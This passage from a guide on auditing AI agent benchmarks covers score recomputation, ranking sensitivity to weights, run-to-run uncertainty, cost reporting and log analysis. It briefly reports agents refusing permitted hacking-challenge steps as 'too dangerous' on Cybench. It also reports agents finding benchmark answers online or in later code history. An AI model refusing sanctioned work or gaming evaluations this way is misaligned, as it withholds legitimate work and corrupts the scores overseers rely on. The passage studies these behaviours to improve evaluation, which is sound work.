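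| The weights, rounding and tie rule | Recompute the totals and ranks |
| The exclusions and the rule for choosing submissions | Confirm that the right runs counted |
| The link between accounts and teams | Give each run to the right team |
| A fingerprint of the submitted code | Confirm that the released code is the code that ran |

Competitions often omit details needed to recompute a score. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) examined 150 competitions with 549 tasks. Only 26% of the tasks came with information about the evaluation software, and only 18% came with a rule for missing results.

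Recording the scorer's version matters most when a benchmark changes over time. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, stores the version of the scoring rules with every record and never pools records from different versions. Its scorer uses no AI model, so rescoring the same answers gives identical values.

A judge model may give a different verdict the second time it reads the same trajectory. Organisers who use one should release the stored verdicts so that others can recompute the ranking exactly. They should also release the judge's prompt and model version so that others can rerun the judge and measure how much its verdicts change. That would have been useful at CODS, since Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts are subjective, particularly on hallucination.

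Others can recompute a benchmark's scores even when its data is confidential. *Can Event Detectors Leave the Broadcast Camera?* (2026), a study of software that detects events in tennis videos, releases each method's stored predictions and the scores they should produce, but not the videos. The scoring program needs only a standard Python installation, and it reproduced every pooled number to the last digit. Organisers with private maintenance data could release task numbers and verdicts in the same way.

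For component scores, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared file format that records each measure's range, whether higher is better, who ran the evaluation and with what settings. It gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, which differed because of the harness. The project's repository keeps both results, and contributors fix errors by adding an explicit correction, so the old number stays visible.

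Recomputing the CODS ranking requires knowing which accounts belonged to which team. Three of the top four teams, including the winner, had their planning entry under one account and their execution entry under another, and the organisers matched accounts to teams by hand. The ranking required entries in both tracks, so someone who had only the platform's export would have seen six competitors with one track each and excluded them all. OpenDriveLab, which runs autonomous-driving competitions, avoids the problem by limiting each team to one submission account.

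Patel and colleagues also list how they cleaned the CODS spreadsheets. They merged team names that differed only in capital letters, dropped blank rows, kept each team's latest registration form, and resolved a duplicate planning entry by keeping the higher public score. These rules are sensible, but an outsider who didn't know them could get a different list of teams.

The code archive for the winner's execution entry was incomplete, so Patel and colleagues do not treat the accessible code as the version the organisers evaluated. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, lets an outsider check whether two versions match. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that review biomedical literature, publishes hashes of each agent's code and logs for every task, and a program checks every entry in its results tables against the stored data.

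### Auditable, audited and robust

A score is auditable if outsiders can recompute it, but it is audited only once somebody has checked it for errors. A ranking is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to how the organisers computed it. A competition can have the first property without the other two, though people often treat all three as one.

The organisers of Capsule Vision 2024, a competition to classify images from swallowable cameras, released 27 files of competitors' predictions on a public set of 16,132 images. In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) were able to score 25 of the files, and 24 matched the reported scores. The released files made it possible to check the scores, but the one mismatch came to light only when someone recomputed them.

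Choi and colleagues then rescored the 24 matching files without the images from the largest source, and 19 entries changed rank. That source supplied 72% of the images, so removing it is a severe change, and the competition used a separate test for its final ranking. Still, the result shows that correct arithmetic is little evidence that a ranking would hold on a different mix of data. Choi and colleagues also point out that a matching score doesn't prove that a team kept the test images out of its training data.

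An auditor also has to decide how to treat missing records. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for ways that answers could have leaked to agents in nine set-ups of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on a range of benchmarks. They assessed three possible routes for each set-up, marking a route "closed" only if they had complete evidence that it was, and "unknown" if they had no evidence either way. None of the 27 assessments was "closed", although they confirmed leaks in only four set-ups.

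A competition score should likewise be treated as unverified, rather than correct or wrong, if nobody can find the verdicts behind it. Audits also involve judgement. Two of the researchers coded the evidence independently and initially agreed on only 77% of 117 items.

### The CODS formula, worked for the top two teams

CODS combined three components in each track and then combined the tracks:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

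final score = 0.4 × planning score + 0.6 × execution score

Patel and colleagues call t-match a "semantic" signal but do not explain how the organisers calculated it. An outsider can copy the values from the ranking workbook but can't recompute them from the runs.

For Smart Maintenance Crew, the winner, the public and hidden parts of the planning score are 0.6 × 71.43 + 0.3 × 45.45 = 56.493. The published planning score is 56.528, so t-match added 0.035 and must have been about 0.35. The same subtraction gives the other t-match values in this table:

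| | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: public, hidden | 71.43, 45.45 | 72.73, 54.55 |
| Planning: t-match | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Planning score | 56.528 | 60.049 |
| Execution: public, hidden | 72.73, 45.45 | 63.64, 54.55 |
| Execution: t-match | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Execution score | 57.318 | 54.593 |
| Final score | 57.002 | 56.775 |

The public and hidden scores run from 0 to 100, but t-match runs from 0 to 1. A perfect t-match would therefore add only 0.1 points to a track score instead of the 10 points implied by its nominal weight of 10%, so its real weight was about 0.1%.

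Multiplying t-match by 100 to put it on the same scale moves WaterLevel into first place. The original winner's track scores become about 59.99 and 61.77, for a final score of 61.06. WaterLevel's become about 64.60 and 58.95, for a final score of 61.21. These figures use rounded t-match values and give WaterLevel a lead of 0.15, while Patel and colleagues report 0.126.

The correction shows that the organisers' stated weights are inconsistent with their published ranking, but it does not prove that WaterLevel had the better agents. WaterLevel's lead on the corrected scale is even smaller than the winner's official lead of 0.227, and it depends entirely on an undefined measure that had almost no correlation with public scores (−0.01 in planning and −0.22 in execution).

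The official margin is also tiny compared with the value of a single task. In the final score, a task's 9.09 points become:

| | Planning task | Execution task |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 2.18 | 3.27 |
| Hidden | 1.09 | 1.64 |

The winning margin is about 7% of the score for one public execution task. If WaterLevel had passed one more task of any kind, or the winner had failed one more, the two would have swapped places.

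Third place was even closer. LostSouls officially took it with 51.864 to BlueCube's 51.863. The published scores imply that both teams had exactly 51.818 without t-match, so in exact arithmetic the team with the higher weighted t-match should come third, whatever scale t-match is on. But Patel and colleagues report that rescaling t-match puts BlueCube ahead.

Rounding is the likely explanation. If the organisers entered scores to two decimal places, a final score could be off by up to about 0.004, which is more than the gap between the teams. The winner's margin also suggests rounding. Patel and colleagues report a margin of 0.230 without t-match, which is what the two-decimal scores give, while exact fractions give 0.234. LostSouls may therefore have won a ₹25,000 prize because the scores were rounded in a spreadsheet.

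### How much the winner depends on the weights

Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 settings. They varied the execution weight from 0 to 1, giving planning the remainder, and multiplied t-match by factors from 1 to 100. The official winner stayed first in 44% of the settings. They also compared each new ranking with the official one using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which averaged 0.61.

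They describe the settings with a different winner as "a majority of plausible alternatives", but many of the 80 settings are not plausible. At an execution weight of 0, with t-match unchanged, WaterLevel and BlueCube tie for first. At a weight of 1, a team called horizon wins by 0.005 after finishing ninth officially. Organisers who run two tracks would not give one of them a weight of 0. There is also no reason to multiply t-match by a number like 30, since only a factor of 100 puts it on the same scale as the other scores. The figure of 44% depends partly on how many extreme settings the grid included.

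It is more informative to find the weight at which the top two teams swap. WaterLevel led by 3.521 in planning and trailed by 2.725 in execution. With an execution weight of w, they tie when:

3.521(1 − w) = 2.725w, so w = 0.564

With t-match on the 0 to 100 scale, the winner changes at a weight of about 0.62. The t-match fault changed the winner because the official weight of 0.6 falls between the two values. At 0.55, WaterLevel would have won with or without the fault, and at 0.65 Smart Maintenance Crew would have. The organisers gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and more relevant to real use, which is a reason to go above 0.5 but not to choose 0.6 over 0.55.

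CODS is not unusual in this. *BenchScope* (2026) ranks 4,576 language models by their combined results on six benchmarks. When it varied the weights moderately at random, first place changed 19% of the time. Removing one benchmark that nearly duplicated another left the overall order almost the same (Kendall's tau of 0.946), but the leader dropped to fourth. Because a high tau can hide a change of winner, organisers should separately report how often first place changes.

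*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) is a good example of how to report a score that depends on subjective choices. Its composite score for language models contains four constants that its creators set by judgement, so the paper recalculates the ranking under other rules and lists which results still hold. The same models make up the top four under every rule tried, but fifth and sixth place swap under several, so readers can rely on the membership of the top four and disregard the order of the next two.

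### An unexplained score of 71.43

The winner's planning entry has a public score of 71.43, which matches 5/7 but no number of passes out of 11. Patel and colleagues do not explain the figure, and one passage in the retrospective describes the entry as tied with others at 72.73. The published planning score of 56.528 fits 71.43 but not 72.73, so the ranking used 71.43.

An outsider could have spotted the anomaly from the final table alone. In a track score, a hidden task is worth 2.727 points and a public task twice that, so every track score should be a whole multiple of 2.727, plus the few hundredths of a point from t-match. The winner's planning score is the only one of the 22 track scores in the table that doesn't fit this pattern.

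The retrospective's run counts may explain the score of 71.43. It reports 244 runs for six of the development tasks, 243 for task 400, and 242 each for tasks 405, 424, 604 and 607, so the missing verdicts are all on the five highest-numbered tasks. Two interrupted runs would produce these counts if agents took the tasks in numerical order, with one run stopping after six tasks and the other after seven. Five passes in the seven-task run, divided by seven instead of 11, would give 71.43.

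This is only a hypothesis. Other combinations of missing verdicts could produce the same counts, which also pool both tracks, and the score could have a different cause, such as a typing error. The number of passes matters a great deal, though. If everything else stayed the same, the winner's result would have been:

| Public planning score | Final score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 8/11 (72.73) | 57.31 | 1 |
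| 5/7 (71.43), as published | 57.00 | 1 |
| 7/11 (63.64) | 55.13 | 2 |
| 6/11 (54.55) | 52.95 | 2 |
| 5/11 (45.45) | 50.77 | 5 |

The team's proper rank can't be worked out from this table either. If this run had scored lower, the organisers might have selected another of the team's submissions, with its own hidden score. Nothing in the retrospective suggests that the team did anything wrong, and competitors do not control how a platform handles an interrupted run. The 11 verdicts for this submission would settle the question. Patel and colleagues say they have released the scoring traces, so someone may be able to look up the verdicts.

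Missing results have also caused trouble in image-segmentation competitions, where programs outline structures such as organs. Maier-Hein and colleagues recalculated rankings for 56 segmentation tasks from 2015. Some competitions ignored missing results when they averaged scores. Under that rule, 25% of the 419 programs that did not win could have come first if their teams had submitted only the most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. An agent that crashes on hard tasks would unintentionally get the same advantage if a benchmark ignored its missing results.

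### A procedure to follow before publishing

Organisers can avoid most of these problems with about a day's work, provided they keep the records and publish the rules before submissions open.

The formula needs unit checks, which are small tests with known answers. An invented team with perfect results should score 100, but the CODS formula would have given it 90.1, which would have exposed the t-match fault. Organisers should also raise each component in turn from its minimum to its maximum and confirm that the total changes by that component's stated weight. Another check should reject any percentage that is impossible given the number of tasks.

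Each penalty needs its own test, using a run that should trigger it. The organisers of a driving competition found that one part of the evaluation had left out the calculation for leaving the road, according to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge*. They plan to rerun only the evaluation stage on existing submissions, which they can do because the competition separates driving from scoring.

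Then someone who did not build the ranking should recompute it. This person should get only the files the organisers intend to release and write new code instead of reusing the original spreadsheet. The calculation should use exact fractions and round only at the end. If the two results differ for any team, the organisers should explain why before they announce a winner.

CG SHOP, a computational geometry competition, offers a good example of how to respond to an error found after scores are public. Because of a bug, its verifier had accepted a few invalid solutions. The organisers announced the bug, fixed it and re-verified every submission. They published the final ranking after checking, partly with pen and paper, that any remaining changes to individual scores could not alter the order.

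Organisers should then run the weight sweep over a plausible range chosen before they see the results, such as an execution weight from 0.5 to 0.7, and publish the weights at which first place changes. They should not pick new weights afterwards, because they would know which team each choice favours. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free software for examining how uncertain a competition's results are, so organisers don't have to write all of this analysis themselves.

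Finally, the rules should state how to score a missing verdict and when two teams share a place. The simplest fair policy for a missing verdict is to rerun the task if the platform failed and to count a failure if the agent crashed. The threshold for a tie should be close to the value of the task worth the fewest points, since smaller gaps come from rounding and minor components. At CODS, a threshold of one point would have produced four shared places. Smart Maintenance Crew and WaterLevel would have been joint winners, and LostSouls and BlueCube would have shared third.

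## Reporting uncertainty, cost and agent set-up

Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what appeared to be the same model. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon trying to decide which score to cite. They could not, because the reports had used different scaffolds and one scaffold's version was hard to recover. Even if outsiders can recompute a score from its verdicts, they need to know what set-up produced it and how much it would change in another run.

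| Item | What to publish with the score |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and date of the run |
| Scaffold and environment | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and a fingerprint of the container |
| Inference settings | Temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), reasoning effort and length limits |
| Runs | Number per task, and whether the score is their average or the best of them |
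| Spread | An interval, and which kinds of variation it covers |
| Cost | Tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time, and money at a stated price |
| Baselines | The score of a null agent and, if possible, of a person |
| Known faults | Broken tasks and scorer errors, with their likely effect |

ABC's reporting items cover most of the last four rows except cost, which ABC does not ask for.

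### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, in which a model answers fixed questions without tools. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, then averaged the scores for the fields that applied.

| Field | Main requirements for full marks | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
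|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, tools, stopping rule and container fingerprint | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and number of attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Named categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
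| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Under the coding rules, a container's name and tag earn only partial credit for reporting the software version, because a maintainer can later attach the same tag to different software. A fingerprint computed from the container's contents earns full credit, but none of the eight agent papers gave one. None reported the cost of running its agents either. AgentBench came closest, with an approximate number of model calls.

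The audit is a pilot. One person scored each paper in a single pass, and scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from their abstracts and repository pages because the full text failed to load. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it provides little evidence of how companies report results on them today.

Some of the scoring is inconsistent. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks on cost for reporting the compute used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training time but got 0 because it left out the cost of running the models. If MBPP had also got 0, the static mean would have been 0.59. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute the low agent mean partly to the scaffold field, but that field's mean of 0.44 is above the overall agent mean of 0.38, and leaving it out would lower the agent mean to 0.36. The gap between the static and agent means comes from the other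 fields, mainly cost and benchmark identity.

A result with a high disclosure score can still be wrong. For example, a team could fully document a run on tasks that were in the model's training data. A careful team could also document its work badly. MLE-bench scored 0.30 in this audit but had the highest ABC score of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 assessment, though the missing full text may account for part of the difference.

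Much of this information could be collected automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for a machine-readable record, along with patches of about 30 lines that make two existing agent systems write such a record after every run. The template has no fields for the spread of scores or for baselines, so organisers would need to add those fields.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found about scaffolds and cost

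The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) replaces each benchmark's own set-up with a common harness. An agent's developer only has to provide one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL runs the agent separately from the benchmark's software, spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, and records the tokens and price of every model call. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same scaffold.

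Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with specialised ones on three benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general one was usually cheaper. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. Testing all the models with only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

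Costs varied much more than accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points. The two agents use different models as well as different scaffolds, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error for the benchmark's 300 tasks, so a buyer would have little reason to pay nine times as much for the more expensive agent.

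Reports should give token counts as well as costs because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, has fallen by 80% since its release. Reports should also give the date of the run, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers switch a model name to a different model without notice.

Figures for tokens, model calls and time are more informative when organisers break them down by type of task. The CODS platform logged all three automatically. Patel and colleagues report about 244,000 tokens for work-order tasks and 35,000 for forecasting tasks. Agents almost never solved the work-order tasks, so an agent that gave up on them immediately would have looked much more efficient while losing few, if any, points.

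Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a later and larger set of HAL results to see how far its rankings would hold under new conditions. They measure this on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone, which should hold whatever the scaffold, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Their formula for models is:

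reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T and S measure how much the models' relative performance depends on the task and on the scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. In a benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts) but leaves S/s unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, they estimate it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

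These estimates are rough because each benchmark had results for only two or three scaffolds. They still support naming both the model and the scaffold in each leaderboard row, and running each model in several scaffolds when the goal is to rank models alone.

### The uncertainty in a score on 11 tasks

The highest public score at CODS was 8 of 11 tasks. If an agent got that score in a single run, a standard 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would be about 43% to 90%. The interval reflects both chance differences between runs and the choice of tasks, and a single run isn't enough to separate them.

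An invented agent with known success rates makes the separation possible. Of the 11 tasks, it always passes five, never passes two, and passes each of the other four half the time, so its average score is 7 out of 11, or 63.6%.

**Variation between runs.** The variance formula used earlier for the CODS tasks, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), gives 0.25 for each of the four unpredictable tasks and 0 for the others. The variance is therefore 1, and the standard deviation is one task, or 9.1 percentage points. The agent can pass anywhere from 5 to 9 tasks in a single run, and two runs of the same agent will have different scores 73% of the time.

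**Choice of tasks.** The organisers could have picked 11 other tasks of the same kind, with more or fewer that suit the agent. The variance of the success rates around their mean is:

(5 × (1 − 0.636)² + 4 × (0.5 − 0.636)² + 2 × (0 − 0.636)²) / 11 = 0.14

Dividing by the 11 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 11.3 points. This assumes the wider pool of tasks has the same mix as these 11.

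The two variances add up, so the total standard deviation is √(9.1² + 11.3²), or 14.5 points. Repeated runs reduce only the first part:

| Runs of each task | 95% margin for these 11 tasks | 95% margin for tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±18 points | ±28 points |
| 5 | ±8 points | ±24 points |
| 50 | ±3 points | ±22 points |

After 50 runs, the organisers would know almost exactly how well the agent does on these 11 tasks, but little more than before about how well it does on others. If they can do only 55 task runs, they will learn more about the agent's general ability by running 55 different tasks once each (±13 points) than by running 11 tasks five times each (±24). But they would have to write and check 44 more tasks, and single attempts would not show which tasks the agent passes only sometimes.

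### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) names the quantities in the table's last two columns. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

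Evaluators often use one formula for both kinds of accuracy, dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. The formula gives about 14.5 points for the invented agent, but the correct figure for the fixed 11 tasks is 9.1. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show that they differ on similar questions.

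Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models. In plain terms, such a model treats each answer as a contest between an AI model's ability, a, and a question's difficulty, d. A simple version is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, which is 50% when the AI model's ability equals the question's difficulty. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a wider population. It fits all the AI models' answers together, so they all help estimate each question's difficulty. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did.

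The method can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, they were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their success varied more between questions.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. The questions also have to resemble a sample from the population of interest. The CODS organisers chose their tasks by hand, and most were about chillers, so no statistical model could turn the results into an estimate for industrial maintenance in general. Keller and colleagues tested question-answering, not agents, but Hardy and colleagues used mixed models with added terms for the scaffold to analyse HAL.

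### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

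Small differences early in a run can change the outcome. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a web framework. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. On 11 equally unpredictable tasks it would be about 10 points, close to the 9.1 for the invented agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, when each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs needed for each agent is roughly:

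15.7 × (σ/δ)²

On SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. With 11 tasks and the invented agent's spread, detecting a difference of one task takes 16 runs of each agent.

An agent's overall score can be stable across repeated runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, ran one configuration five times and got overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 points. But on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

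### The case for reporting reliability

Someone who wants to use an agent may care as much about whether it succeeds every time as about its average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose several measures of reliability, including outcome consistency. If an agent passes a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

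The invented agent has a consistency of 7/11, or 0.64. Another agent that always passes the same seven tasks and always fails the other four has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the second kind of agent is easier to use safely because people can identify the tasks it fails and deal with them separately. The comment asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends that evaluators report how much results vary on each task.

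Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because a null agent that fails every task would also score 1. Estimates of consistency from a few runs are too high. With five runs, a task that the agent truly passes half the time has a measured consistency of 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the invented agent would appear to score about 0.71.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Outcome consistency was modest for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of model releases, an overall measure of reliability improved much less than accuracy. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so other scaffolds might give different results.

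Reports can also show consistency by giving the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the share that it solves every time (pass^k). One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The average or all-five figure matters for an agent that works unattended, and the at-least-once figure matters if someone can easily recognise a correct answer. Any of these numbers is very hard to interpret if the report doesn't say which one it is.

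### Paying for repeated runs

Running all of HAL's original evaluations five times would cost about $200,000. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated running it there would cost about $20,000.

Organisers can save money by cutting tasks that add little information. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and would still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. This works only for a ranking across all nine benchmarks, since 14 tasks are too few for a precise score on any one of them.

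Statistical methods can also extract more information from a few runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that estimates how success rates are distributed across tasks and uses that distribution to predict results over many attempts. With ten runs per task, the method cut the average error in predicting the share of tasks solved 60 times out of 60 from about 12 points to 5. On two of the paper's three datasets, however, simple counts were more accurate when the number of attempts being predicted was no larger than the number actually run.

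A competition could run every entry a few times and spend the rest of its budget on extra runs of the entries that are close to a prize. It should fix the number of extra runs in advance and average all their scores instead of keeping the best.

### What to release, and when

Full trajectories contain the wording of the tasks and often enough tool output to work out the answers, so publishing them can compromise a hidden test set. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located a benchmark's answers online, sometimes in a public copy of the dataset. Most of the other records reveal little about the tasks, so organisers can publish them immediately.

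| When to release | Records |
|---|---|
| With the score | Model and scaffold versions, settings, number of runs, spread, total cost, baselines and a description of known faults that doesn't reveal the tasks |
| When the hidden tasks are no longer in use | Task wording, reference answers, judge prompts that contain them, verdicts on each task and trajectories |
| To auditors only | Trajectories that contain confidential data, and everything in the row above while the tasks are still in use |

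A competition that will reuse its tasks can delay publishing verdicts on numbered tasks, because competitors would learn from them which tasks to work on. Otherwise, it should publish the verdicts with the final ranking.

Delayed release also gives organisers time to alter or lose records. If they publish a hash of the sealed files on the day they announce the scores, outsiders can later check that the released files are unchanged. Organisers can guard against loss by giving an auditor a copy.

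## Reading trajectories to find out why runs passed or failed

Once organisers or auditors have the trajectories, they can check whether the agents deserved to pass or fail. Researchers call this log analysis. It catches problems that pre-release tests miss, because agents find shortcuts and run into obstacles that nobody anticipated. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both. Some agents on SWE-bench could look up a bug's fix in the software project's later history, which the environment had left accessible. On a cybersecurity benchmark, researchers improved an agent's performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

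### The procedure, applied to Cybench

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example on Cybench, where an agent solves a hacking challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. They ran each of the 40 challenges ten times and got unexpectedly poor results.

The analysis starts with a question. Kirgis and colleagues first asked whether the evaluation had worked as intended, then, after reading some runs, narrowed this to whether refusals had lowered the score. The question determines which mistakes matter most. In their example, an analyst is looking for agents that delete a database. Such cases are rare and false alarms are quick to check by hand, so the main danger is missing a case. An analyst who wants to know how much a behaviour lowers the score has to guard against both missed cases and false alarms.

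The logs have to be complete enough to show why a run passed or failed. An agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, so the trajectory should include the instructions from all three. The log should also record why the run stopped, what the scorer received and what it returned. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the agent answered wrongly or the scorer misjudged the answer. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before starting their analysis. That is reasonable for a study of refusals, but an audit of the harness should keep those runs because they may show where the harness crashes.

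The sample should include passes as well as failures. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs that stopped near a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, tasks that the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easy one. Odd runs are useful for finding problems, but they bias estimates of how common those problems are. An accurate estimate requires a random sample from each group, with the results weighted by group size.

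On Cybench, reading low-scoring runs showed that the agent sometimes declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers then searched every run for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others in different words, so they wrote a codebook, which is a set of definitions that tells everyone how to label a run:

- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
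- Partial refusal: it shows some reluctance but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

An agent can refuse at first and comply later, so the labeler must read the whole run. Dubois and colleagues used a language model to label the runs. In early trials, it sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of classifying the run, so they made the instructions clearer. They also recommend requiring the model to explain its label and cite the relevant passage, because models sometimes describe events that are not in the log.

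People then need to label a sample without seeing the model's labels, or each other's. For subjective labels there should be several people, and the analyst should report how often they agree. Dubois and colleagues considered refusal fairly objective, so one researcher labelled the sample of 400 runs. The model chose the same one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. For the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags, and 1 is perfect.)

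These figures are less reassuring than they look. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the labelling model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. After seeing the results, they also widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that give up and claim the challenge is unsolvable, so the figures are based on the old definition. The new definition risks counting a benchmark fault as a refusal, because an agent that says its environment is broken may be right.

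The next step is to relate the labels to the verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs among passes and among failures. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs, for example, cannot have inflated the score. After that, the analyst can calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(pass | behaviour present) / P(pass | behaviour absent)

If agents passed 5% of the runs with a refusal and 25% of the rest, the ratio of the two pass rates would be 0.2. This wouldn't prove that refusals caused the failures, because agents may refuse more often on hard challenges. Rerunning the same challenges with a prompt that reduces refusals would be a better test.

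Finally, the analyst decides where the cause lies:

| Cause | What the trajectory shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | No agent could have succeeded, or the instructions have several reasonable readings | Repair the task or drop it for everyone |
| Evidence | The log lacks something needed to judge the run | Treat the verdict as unverified and improve the logging |
| Scorer | The verdict contradicts the outcome | Fix the scorer and rescore every run |
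| Agent | The task was sound and the verdict fits what the agent did | Keep the verdict and diagnose the agent |

It is best to rule out the other causes before blaming the agent.

### Runs that failed unfairly

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this order to 150 published runs that had been scored as fails, taken from five benchmarks of web browsing, office work and desktop control. They sampled at random within groups so that no single agent or application would dominate, and set aside eight other runs for practice with the codebook.

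Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs independently. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about anything, plus 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Human agreement or a majority vote settled the labels for those 104 runs, and the researchers accepted the models' shared labels for the other 46.

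| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent at fault | Scorer at fault | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
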